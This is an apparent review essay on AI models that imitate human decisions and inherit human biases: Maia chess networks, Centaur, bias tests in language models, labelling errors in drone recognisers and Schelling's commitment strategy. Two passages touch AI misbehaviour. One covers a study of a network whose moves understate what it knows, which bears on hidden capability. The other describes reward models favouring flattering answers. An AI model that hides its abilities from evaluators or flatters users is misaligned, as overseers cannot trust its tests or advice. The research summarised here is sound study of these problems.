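*Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), presents the newest version, Maia-3. In a different test, which used faster games, Maia-3 matched 57.1 per cent of moves, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and 55.9 per cent for the previous record holder, a program called Allie. Allie did slightly better with a search than without one, so searching does not always harm performance as it did with the original Maia.

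Maia-3 represents a player's strength as a mixture of two lists of 128 numbers, both learned in training. One list stands for a rating of 0 and the other for a rating of 5000, far above any person's. For a player with rating *k*, the mixture is

*e*ₖ = *γ* × *e*(weak) + (1 − *γ*) × *e*(strong), where *γ* = (5000 − *k*) / 5000

A rating of 1100 therefore mixes 78 per cent of the weak list with 22 per cent of the strong one, and a rating of 1900 mixes 62 per cent with 38 per cent. Nothing else in the network changes. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), raising the rating brings later stages of the network's processing into use.

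Others have gone back to written rules. In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) wrote textbook advice, such as controlling the centre and not moving the queen too early, into a program. They then trained a simple model on how each move affected these aims, and report that prediction improved by 25 per cent. The method needs an expert to write the rules and covers only openings, much of which the Maia tests left out.

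No program will come close to predicting 100 per cent of players' moves. As Tang and colleagues point out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

### What a network retains when it plays badly

When Maia-2 is given a low rating and blunders, the network may no longer represent the threat on the board, or it may represent the threat but choose a move that doesn't reflect it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests which explanation is right, using more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating but chose the best move at higher ones.

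They then trained probes for 172 features of the board, including threats to particular pieces. A probe is a simple classifier that uses only the network's internal numbers to predict whether a feature is present. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating. The network still contained the information about the threat when it blundered.

Next, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the 8 per cent of the network that turns its internal numbers into a choice of move. In positions not used in training, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. When they trained the layer only on the network's internal numbers at the highest rating, the share was still 80.0 per cent. In a separate test, they amplified the internal signals associated with the relevant threat without retraining any layer.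 This raised the share to 42.7 per cent, while amplifying random signals raised it to only 16.3 per cent.

These figures come only from positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high rating, so they do not mean that it could play 83 per cent of all moves correctly at a low one. Each new layer was also trained on one kind of threat and generally did worse than the original layer on the others. The 172 features were all facts about the current position, such as whether a piece is under attack. Tang and colleagues had earlier found that probes could recover a broader judgement, which side stands better, more accurately at higher ratings, so a low rating may remove some of this less concrete information.

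The experiment shows that a machine can make a human-like mistake without the ignorance that may cause it in a person. A beginner who loses a rook may never have noticed the attack on it. Maia-2 can lose the rook in the same position while its internal numbers still record the attack, and a small change to the network is enough to save the rook. An inspector who judged such a machine only by its moves would underestimate what it could do after that change. Jiao and colleagues add that their results do not show that language models work the same way, or that a poorly performing machine is deliberately hiding its abilities.

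### Centaur and ten million choices

Maia predicts only chess moves. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict behaviour in any psychological experiment that can be written out as text. They built a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 experiments. In many of the experiments, people learned by trial and error which of several options gave the highest rewards. Others tested memory or decisions under risk.

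Each training text contained the experiment's instructions and a choice-by-choice record of one person's entire session. Training penalised prediction errors only on the words that recorded the person's choices, so Centaur learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters write instructions. Binz and colleagues left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

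They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and then tried Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training. They scored it with the same penalty that developers use in pretraining, averaged over the choices that people made. This average was 0.44 for Centaur on new participants, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table converts such scores back into typical probabilities, so 0.44 becomes 64 per cent:

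| | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Similar task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 19% | 15% | none available |

The new story used flying carpets instead of spaceships looking for treasure on distant planets. This was a mild change, and the three-option task was also similar to others in the training data. Centaur's advantage over Llama was small in logical reasoning, the most demanding of these tests. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

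In these tests Centaur received a person's real choices up to that point and had to predict only the next one. Simulating a whole session is harder, because each choice then depends on the model's own earlier choices. In one gambling task, Centaur's simulated sessions earned an average of 54.1 points and people's earned 52.8. In another task, people learn in either of two ways or a mixture of both, and Centaur's sessions showed the same spread, which other language models have often failed to reproduce. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on economic games, it predicted people's behaviour correctly 64 per cent of the time and artificial agents' behaviour 35 per cent of the time.

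Other researchers have since used Centaur outside the psychology laboratory. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues tested it on nine studies of how programmers understand code and found its answers closer to the programmers' than Llama's were. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents that ran experiments on 25 Centaur-simulated participants at a time and developed theories that could carry over to real people.

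### Whether predicting behaviour explains it

Some cognitive scientists deny that Centaur models human thought at all. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They argue that a theory of the mind must describe mechanisms that rule some things out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. But Centaur's training method would probably fit invented data in which people did so just as well as it fits real data.

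Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, looked for behaviour that no person could produce. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, he and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. It could also give reaction times of one millisecond when prompted. Bowers concluded that nobody should trust it beyond its training data. His group's critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, still praises the collection of experiments as a valuable resource.

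*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying mistake an "ascription fallacy", in which people infer that a machine works as they do because it produces human-like results. Da Pelo and colleagues gave five other language models information about how the spaceship task works, without training them on human choices, and these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. The comparison is rough because they had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, whereas Centaur's came directly from the model. But if the result holds, a model can closely match human behaviour on this task without human-like mechanisms or training on human choices.

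Binz and colleagues claim less than some of their critics suggest. They present Centaur as a model that can predict and simulate behaviour, and say the next step should be to turn it into a theory. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that the published article makes a weaker claim than an earlier draft did. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur's internal numbers predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that such a correlation could arise merely because the model and the people were doing the same task.

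Binz and colleagues' best reply is an example of a model without a theory helping researchers find one. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each product favourably. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people took the product with more favourable ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that contradicted this rule, in which people preferred a product with fewer favourable ratings but a more reliable expert behind it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new formula, which anyone can read, fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

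The dispute matters less to someone who only wants predictions in conditions like those of the training data. A navy could use Centaur to predict how its officers will answer a familiar kind of question without caring how the model works. The critics' point becomes important when conditions change. People forget a long string of digits because their memory is limited, and that limit applies in any situation. If a model reproduces the forgetting without the limit, nobody can be sure under which conditions it will stop forgetting.

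### The average person and the particular one

A model can copy people in general without copying anyone in particular. Suppose ten chess players have the same rating, and a certain type of position offers a pawn that is dangerous to take. Four of them always take it and six never do. There are three ways to imitate them:

- A model that always plays the most probable move never takes the pawn. It predicts these players correctly 60 per cent of the time, but it makes none of their mistakes.
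- A model that chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities takes the pawn 40 per cent of the time. That is the right error rate for the group, but no player in the group behaves that way.
- A model of one particular player always takes the pawn or never takes it, and can be right every time.

The accuracy figures for Maia, a chess network trained on human games, measure how often it predicts the move a person played. A network that always picks the most likely human move can play better than the people it learned from, because it leaves out mistakes that only a minority make. An army that wanted a simulated enemy to blunder as often as real people do would need a network that reproduces those rarer mistakes too. To anticipate a particular general, it would need a network that imitates that individual.

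Chess researchers have made progress in modelling individual players. Monroe and colleagues describe earlier work in which a program reliably identified players from a few of their games, and fine-tuning Maia on one person's games improved its predictions of that person's moves. A more recent method needs only a few games because it starts from players who resemble the new one. Centaur can adapt to a person to some extent, since it receives that person's earlier choices in the session. But Binz and colleagues had no systematic information on participants' age, personality or social position, and their data came mostly from educated people in rich Western countries.

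### What chess has and war lacks

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess because computers play it better than any person, websites have recorded an enormous number of decisions with their exact context, and the players range from beginners to world champions. A chess position also contains nearly everything the player could see, so the network can start from almost the same information.

The studies of military decisions described earlier are tiny by comparison, and much of the other evidence comes from investigations of single disasters. Armed forces also record drone video, radar tracks and exercises, and they may hold far more data than they publish. But a video of a checkpoint does not show what the soldier had heard on the radio, how long he had been awake, or what he could see from where he stood.

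Even a complete record would not reliably show which shots were mistakes. Stockfish can estimate that a chess move cut a player's chance of winning from 60 to 45 per cent, but no program can make a similar estimate for a shot at an approaching car. Investigators may learn afterwards who was in the car, but not what would have happened if the soldier had waited. Developers could use Maia's method to predict when soldiers fire, because that requires only a record of what they did. Predicting when soldiers fire wrongly, as the blunder networks do for chess moves, would also require someone to label the errors.

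Simulators solve part of this problem, because the people who write a scenario know which aircraft are hostile. A navy could record thousands of officers in simulated engagements and train a network to predict their mistakes. The network could help identify situations in which many officers go wrong, or give trainees a realistic opponent. It would reveal less about fear, because officers in a simulator know their lives are not at risk.

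The chess studies have a similar gap. The Maia researchers removed moves by players who were almost out of time, because such moves are noisy and sometimes close to random. This made sense for their purpose, but those hurried moves are probably the closest thing in chess to a decision made under fire.

A weapon trained to match people's recorded decisions would learn their common mistakes even if nobody wanted it to, as in the earlier example of frightened soldiers. Maia's developers could use Stockfish to find the blunders in their data, but the weapon's developers would have no comparable tool for finding the mistakes in theirs.

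## Human biases in language models that no one put there on purpose

Maia and Centaur make human mistakes because their developers trained them to predict what people would do. Developers of ordinary language models want accurate answers. If these models still make human mistakes, they have acquired a human failing that neither a programmer nor a careless operator introduced. Researchers have found such mistakes, but they disagree about how closely they resemble people's and where they come from.

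### Scoring a bias

A single wrong answer is poor evidence of a bias, because a model can be wrong for many reasons. Researchers therefore ask the same question in two versions, a neutral one and a loaded one that adds something that should make no difference. A shift in the average answer between the two indicates a bias.

In one test, the model plays a quality manager at a semiconductor company and decides what share of the testing equipment to use for a new procedure. The loaded version begins with the question, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" Psychologists use the term anchoring for people's tendency to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one.

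The size of a bias score means little without the formula used to calculate it. Suppose the model's answers average 50 per cent in the neutral version and 60 per cent in the loaded one. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) divides the difference by the larger answer, which gives 10/60, or about 0.17. Scores run from −1 to 1, and are positive if the answer moved as a person's would and negative if it moved the other way. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) divides by the length of the scale instead, so the same answers score 0.10.

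A positive score means that the added words changed the answer, but the change may not have been irrational. If a colonel asks a staff officer whether he plans to commit more than 74 per cent of the reserve, the officer may reasonably take the number as a hint.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues asked whether such biases come from pretraining, fine-tuning or chance. Chance plays a part through the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples.

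Itzhak and colleagues used two language models whose training data is public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with about 7 and 11 billion adjustable numbers. OLMo's own fine-tuning data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, while T5's, Flan, contains more than 1,000 kinds of language task. They fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset, with three seeds for each combination, and scored the twelve resulting models on 32 biases, most of them with 1,000 pairs of questions.

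The random seed alone could change a bias score a great deal. Three copies of OLMo, fine-tuned on Tulu-2 with different seeds, scored 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60 for framing, the tendency to answer differently when the same facts are reworded. They scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, but all three got 45 or 46 per cent on a test of general knowledge. Testing one copy for bias would therefore have revealed little about the biases of another.

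Averages over the three seeds were more informative. The table shows three of the 32 biases. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
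| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing and belief bias depended on the pretrained model, whichever data it was fine-tuned on. Loss aversion depended instead on the fine-tuning data, although its scores varied between random seeds.

To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together. Models with different pretraining were on average 12 per cent further apart than models with the same pretraining. For fine-tuning data, the difference was only 4 per cent. They also calculated a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are compact and well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. The first column of figures below uses the 32 scores, and the others use separate scores for thousands of individual scenarios:

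| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

A standard sorting algorithm that had no information about the models' training also grouped the OLMo and T5 models by their pretraining, with two exceptions.

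The last column shows a check on six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral. The main experiment used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and, as with Centaur, only adds numbers to the pretrained ones, which might have made pretraining look more important than it is. The other groups had adjusted all the numbers in their models, and pretraining still separated the models better than fine-tuning data did.

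Grouping the models by pretraining gives the higher silhouette score in every comparison, but all the scores are low, so the groups overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining text, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. All the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They were fine-tuned to imitate example answers, so the main experiment did not test fine-tuning on people's preferences.

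Itzhak and colleagues found almost no bias in OLMo and T5 before fine-tuning, on the few measures they report for that stage. They suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. Alternatively, a model without fine-tuning may follow instructions too poorly for the test to detect a bias.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence for the importance of pretraining. A reward model is a program that stands in for human raters during fine-tuning by scoring a language model's answers. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, and the study found that the reward model's scores still reflected the original model's values. Training on more data about people's preferences reduced this influence. The finding concerns values, however, not errors of reasoning.

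### Errors that people do not make

If models simply inherited people's reasoning, their mistakes should look like people's mistakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found that most did not. They gave seven models twelve puzzles, ten times each. Nine were classic problems, including several by Kahneman and Tversky, and three were reworded versions that people find easier. For each wrong answer, they recorded whether it showed the bias that the puzzle was designed to reveal in people. The table gives percentages of each model's 120 answers:

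| | Correct | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 65.0 | 12.5 | 21.7 | 0.8 |
| Bard | 59.2 | 8.3 | 32.5 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.3 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.2 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.7 | 16.7 | 60.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.0 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.7 |

Only about one wrong answer in five was human-like. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times in three, but most people think switching makes no difference because two doors are left. Llama 2 7B also answered that it made no difference, but not for the human reason. It explained that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, which contradicts its answer. On another puzzle, Bard correctly worked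 out that two letters needed turning over, then named only one of them.

The models were also inconsistent, often answering a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Of the three reworded puzzles, only one became easier for most models. Llama 2 70B often refused to answer. It declined the best-known test of the conjunction fallacy, about a bank clerk called Linda, on the grounds that the question contained harmful gender stereotypes.

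These figures are out of date, since developers have replaced all seven models with much stronger ones, but they still matter because later writers sometimes misreport them. *CogBias* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that GPT-4 neglected base rates and committed the conjunction fallacy about as often as people do, which is hard to reconcile with five human-like errors in 120 answers.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also describe an earlier study by Hagendorff and colleagues, in which OpenAI's small models typically gave odd wrong answers, larger ones gave the wrong answers that people find intuitive, and GPT-4 was mostly right. Human-like error on such puzzles may have been a stage that models passed through.

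### Where newer models have improved

Many newer systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. On simple gambles, these steps seem to remove much of the bias. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices, such as whether to take a 70 per cent chance of $100. They compared both the models and the people with an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the highest average payoff.

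The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with this ideal chooser's at 0.86 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The order of the options barely affected these models, nor did it matter much whether the text described gains or losses. Conversational models, which answer without intermediate reasoning steps, correlated with the ideal at less than 0.5, and the wording affected them more than it affected people. None of the leading models closely resembled people, and the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

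Ge and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning, because otherwise similar open models fell into different groups depending on whether they had received it. But they tested only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out people's departures from the ideal. When the models had to work out the odds from a list of past results, all the leading ones moved away from the ideal chooser and towards people's choices, and the conversational ones moved dramatically.

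Zhou and colleagues also report that larger models are more rational overall. But better scores on tests with clear right answers do not show how a model will respond to a staff officer's question, which usually describes a situation without giving probabilities.

### Wording that still matters

Models that answer directly can still be extremely sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used variations on a problem by Tversky and Kahneman. In one, a disease threatens 600 people. In the gain version, the safe programme saves 200 people for certain, and the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the same safe programme as 400 people dying for certain.

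Across four problems of this kind, Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 84 per cent of the time when the text described gains and 5 per cent when it described losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest gap, at 97 and 70 per cent. All six models chose the safe option more often for gains than for losses, as people tend to. A group of 198 students showed a gap of 19 percentage points when they had read little or no further information. This comparison is rough because the students saw gains and losses in different problems and always in the same order.

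Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models read up to four short cards about matters such as cost and timing. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the risky option, so they may have narrowed GPT-4.1's gap by giving it better reasons to choose the safe one, not just by making it less sensitive to wording.

In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how wording affected the choices of five models, including the reasoning model o3, in international crises. The models chose between a certain half point, an even chance of one point and a one-in-four chance of two points, all worth half a point on average. In a border dispute, they matched the other side's military deployment 75 per cent of the time when Payne stressed territory under threat, but only about 33 per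 cent of the time when he stressed an opportunity. They otherwise negotiated, and chose to escalate only once in the three crises written in English. When Payne translated the border dispute into French, they escalated 12 times in 245 answers.

Payne's figures do not support his abstract's claim that effects were far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. The largest effect by far came from a sports scenario with two minutes left to play. When the score was tied, the models chose the safest tactic 89 per cent of the time, and when their team was 15 points behind, they chose the riskiest 86 per cent of the time. In a scenario about changing careers, all five models took fewer risks when facing losses, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts.

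The sports result is also weak evidence of irrationality, because a team that is far behind needs a risky play that a tied team does not. The border dispute has a milder form of this problem. Some people would think force more justified to recover their own territory than to exploit an opportunity, so the two versions may differ in more than wording.

Payne also stripped out the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in symbols. They rated the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. In the crisis stories, o3 usually calculated correctly that the options were equal, yet its choice still tended to change with the story. On a broader set of tests, however, Zhou and colleagues found that models reasoned better about concrete situations than abstract ones, so stories do not always make reasoning worse.

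### A bias that persists and others that are new

Kraishan tested whether longer reasoning removes biases. He gave seven models 30 pairs of questions about management decisions, covering six biases, and collected 12,350 answers. Anchoring persisted. Its score averaged 0.163 and was positive in every model, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly. Claude's bias did not reliably fall as its reasoning grew from nothing to an average of about 620 tokens, or pieces of words. GPT-5.1 is a weaker test because it wrote about the same amount whatever limit Kraishan requested. An instruction to restate every number in the question reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested for it, but only by about a tenth, which could be chance.

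More surprisingly, the framing scores averaged −0.336, meaning the wording moved the models in the opposite direction from people. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to persist with a failing project were also reversed in all seven models, but each bias was tested with only five questions, so the choice of questions could explain these reversals. Kraishan suggests that fine-tuning may have overcorrected the models, but did not test this. A reversed bias is no more rational than the usual one, because the answer still depends on something irrelevant.

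Itzhak and colleagues drew on the same collection of questions, and their OLMo models had framing scores of about +0.5. The formulas differ, but the signs are comparable. If the contrast holds up with more questions, later training can reverse a bias from pretraining, not just weaken it.

The framing effect was absent in reasoning models in one experiment, strong in models that answered directly in another, and reversed in both kinds of model in a third. The experiments used different questions, and the term "framing" covers tasks ranging from a gamble with stated odds to a manager's choice between products. An army would have to test its chatbot on the kinds of questions its staff ask to find out whether it is sensitive to their wording.

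Other biases have no close human counterpart. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a quiz in which GPT-6 Luna had to pick the original text from four versions. It picked the first option in 97 per cent of queries, although the researchers placed the right answer in each position equally often. Another model, Jev-1.14, picked the first option 51 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Luna probably had little basis for choosing, because it did no better with published texts than with unpublished ones. Even so, few people who were guessing would choose the first option so often. If a planner asked such a model to choose between four routes that it could not tell apart, the order of the list might determine its choice. The researchers dealt with the problem by asking each question four times, with the options rotated, and averaging the results.

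Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that models are also easier to nudge than people, meaning that the way a choice is presented influences them more. Together with the large framing gaps, this suggests that some models exaggerate human biases instead of just copying them. But most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

### Why a machine's errors might resemble a person's

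There are several ways to explain a match between a model's bias and a human one, and they make different predictions:

| Possible source | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Human writing in the pretraining text | The bias appears in unfamiliar stories, varies with language and subject, and fades in pure mathematics |
| Memorised experiments | The bias is strongest in famous versions, or when the question names the experiment |
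| Rewards from human raters | The bias grows when developers fine-tune on ratings, and comes with other habits that please raters |
| Limits similar to people's | The bias shrinks with more time or information, and also appears in machines that never learned from human writing |

Payne's results fit the first explanation well, because his scenarios were new, the effects varied with language and subject, and the effects disappeared when the problems were stated in symbols. The experiment with swapped fine-tuning data fits too, although it could not separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of the models' design. But copying alone does not explain why a model would exaggerate or reverse a bias. Human writing also includes textbooks that explain these biases and how to avoid them, so a model could learn either the error or the correction from it.

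Some results clearly arise because models have memorised the experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which actors unanimously give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. People go along with the actors in about a third of their answers. When Bose presented the task as routine, the model gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When the instructions named Asch's experiment, it conformed 83 per cent of the time, sometimes stating the correct length before giving the group's answer. With invented symbols in place of lines, the figure fell to 39 per cent.

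Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, even when the instructions named the experiment. But when Bose also told the larger model to be warm and cooperative, it conformed 46 per cent of the time on the famous version and 4 per cent on the invented one. One would expect this gap if the model were recalling the famous experiment. Naming the experiment may also work as an instruction, since a model told that it is in a conformity study might infer that it should conform.

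Memorization cannot easily explain biases in new scenarios, but it is hard to rule out. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that developers seldom publish their training data, so there is rarely proof that a model has already processed a test, and that a slightly altered test may not be new enough. Memorization can also hide a bias, because the famous puzzles usually appear in print with their solutions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest this as one reason the models they tested often did better on the classic puzzles than on the easier versions.

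Bias can also enter a language model through human ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives the example of a doctor who settles on asthma too early and discounts later signs of heart failure. If raters judge answers in this way, their error becomes part of the reward model, and a language model trained on its scores may reproduce or amplify it.

Raters can also cause a fault that they do not have themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models tend to overvalue flattering, long or vague answers, and traced these preferences to patterns in the models' training data. A rater who enjoys flattery rewards the model for flattering. In a headquarters, the model's fault could be worse than the rater's if a commander asks a chatbot whether his plan is sound.

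The last explanation is that machines and people take similar shortcuts because they face similar limits. Bose's anchoring results give it some support. The anchor had no effect on the model's estimates of quantities it had learned, but almost completely determined its estimates of quantities Bose had invented. Using the anchor may be sensible for a model or a person with no other information. However, Kraishan found that longer reasoning did not weaken anchoring over the range he tested, which counts against the idea that the models anchored only because they did too little reasoning.

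Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject the comparison altogether. They argue that people form judgments from perception, memory and goals, whereas a language model only continues text, so similar answers come from different processes. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and different processes can still share a limit. For example, two calculators with different circuits will both show one third as 0.3333333 if their displays have the same number of digits.

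No single explanation covers all the results, and different biases may well have different sources. How to remove a bias depends on its source. Filtering the pretraining text would do little to reduce flattery that raters had rewarded, and retraining the raters would not stop a model from reproducing the known result of an experiment it recognised.

### What could reach a drone's image recogniser

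A drone's image recogniser learns from labelled pictures, not human prose, so the experiments on language models are no evidence that it has loss aversion or a habit of flattery. An exception would be a recogniser built from a model trained on captioned pictures, since captions carry some of their writers' assumptions. Even an ordinary recogniser can inherit faults from the people who choose and label its pictures.

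Suppose labellers who expect to find insurgents sort 1,000 pictures of pick-up trucks with something long in the back. A hundred of the trucks carry weapons, and the labellers mark all of these correctly, but they also mark 200 loads of pipe as weapons. Two thirds of the "weapon" labels are wrong, and a recogniser trained on them will learn to treat pipes as weapons. Two hundred random mistakes across all kinds of pictures would largely have cancelled out, but these all affect the same kind of picture because the labellers share an expectation.

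Testing may not reveal the fault. If the same people label the test pictures, a recogniser that has learned their mistake will match their labels and score high for accuracy. Someone would have to check a sample of the labels against what the trucks were carrying.

A recogniser can also go wrong when every label is correct. If all the pictures of tractors come from one region, it may fail on tractors from another. If the developers included no tractors and allowed only the labels "tank" and "truck", it has to call every tractor one or the other.

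The proportion of tanks in the training pictures also matters. Suppose half the vehicles in them were tanks, and the recogniser gives a certain blurred shape a 90 per cent chance of being a tank. If that was accurate for the training pictures, the shape must be nine times as common among tanks as among other vehicles. Suppose the drone then flies over a district where only one vehicle in 100 is a tank. The odds that a vehicle there is a tank are 1 to 99, and seeing the shape raises them to 9 to 99. The recogniser will still give the shape a 90 per cent chance of being a tank, although the actual chance is about 8 per cent.

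A recogniser trained on equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles tends to overestimate the chance that a vehicle is a tank where tanks are rare. People make the same mistake when they ignore how rare something is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The machine got it from the mix of its training examples, not from anyone's reasoning. Whoever chose the examples may have balanced them for a good reason, since a recogniser needs many of each kind. A line of arithmetic can correct the score, but only if someone knows roughly what share of the district's vehicles are tanks.

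## Irrationality as a strategy in crises

In a crisis, a government may gain from seeming unable to act sensibly, whereas anyone who buys a language model or a target recogniser wants it free of biases. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why a government might gain this way in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

Carrying out some threats would hurt the person who makes them as much as the target. A country that threatens nuclear war over a border district might not survive carrying out the threat, and its rival knows this. If the rival expects it to behave sensibly, the threat has no effect. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because he then looks irrational enough to do it.

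Such a threat becomes believable if the person making it cannot help carrying it out. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him, so he would refuse. The seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet or can pay the third person a small sum to cancel it.

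Schelling concluded that "it may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". A sane man who fears extortion can break the hand he uses to sign cheques and gain the same protection that irrationality would give him. Schelling also pointed out that irrationality takes many forms, including inconsistent values, bad calculation, failure to receive messages and randomness. Not all of these help in a conflict. Myerson writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later credited Schelling as the first to point out how much depends on whether someone can make firm commitments.

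### A flexible defender and a committed one

Suppose two nuclear powers dispute a district. The attacker can invade or stay out. If it invades, the defender can yield or retaliate with nuclear weapons. The district is worth 10 to each side, so if the defender yields, the attacker gets +10 and the defender gets −10. If the defender retaliates, each side gets −100. If the attacker stays out, both get 0.

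A flexible defender decides after the invasion. By then yielding costs 10 and retaliating costs 100, so it yields. The attacker foresees this and invades. A committed defender has installed a machine that retaliates automatically, and has made sure the attacker knows. Invading would now cost the attacker 100, so it stays out. The table gives the attacker's result first:

| | Flexible defender | Committed defender |
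|---|---|---|
| Attacker still free to choose | Invasion succeeds: +10, −10 | No invasion: 0, 0 |
| Attacker committed to invading | Invasion succeeds: +10, −10 | Nuclear war: −100, −100 |

The defender does 10 better by giving up its own choice if the attacker is still free to choose. But the attacker may have committed itself too, perhaps by sending irrevocable orders before it hears of the machine. Schelling describes two bargainers who lose a sale because their binding letters, which contain incompatible final offers, cross in the post. Two countries that commit themselves in this way destroy each other. If the chance that the attacker has already committed itself is *r*, a defender that installs the machine loses 100 × *r* on average. That is better than losing the district only if *r* is below 10 per cent.

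Accidents reverse the result in the same way. If the chance of the machine launching on a false alarm during the crisis is *q*, the defender loses 100 × *q* on average even when the attacker stays out. Again the machine is worth having only if *q* is below 10 per cent. If the loss from nuclear war is 10,000 instead of 100, that limit falls to one in a thousand. The risk also builds up over repeated crises, so a machine with a 1 per cent chance of a false launch in each crisis has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one over twenty crises.

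If the machine is assigned to protect the country, launching after an invasion is irrational in the behavioural sense, because yielding would do a tenth of the damage. Installing the machine may still have been rational, since an attacker who is sure it will launch has no reason to invade.

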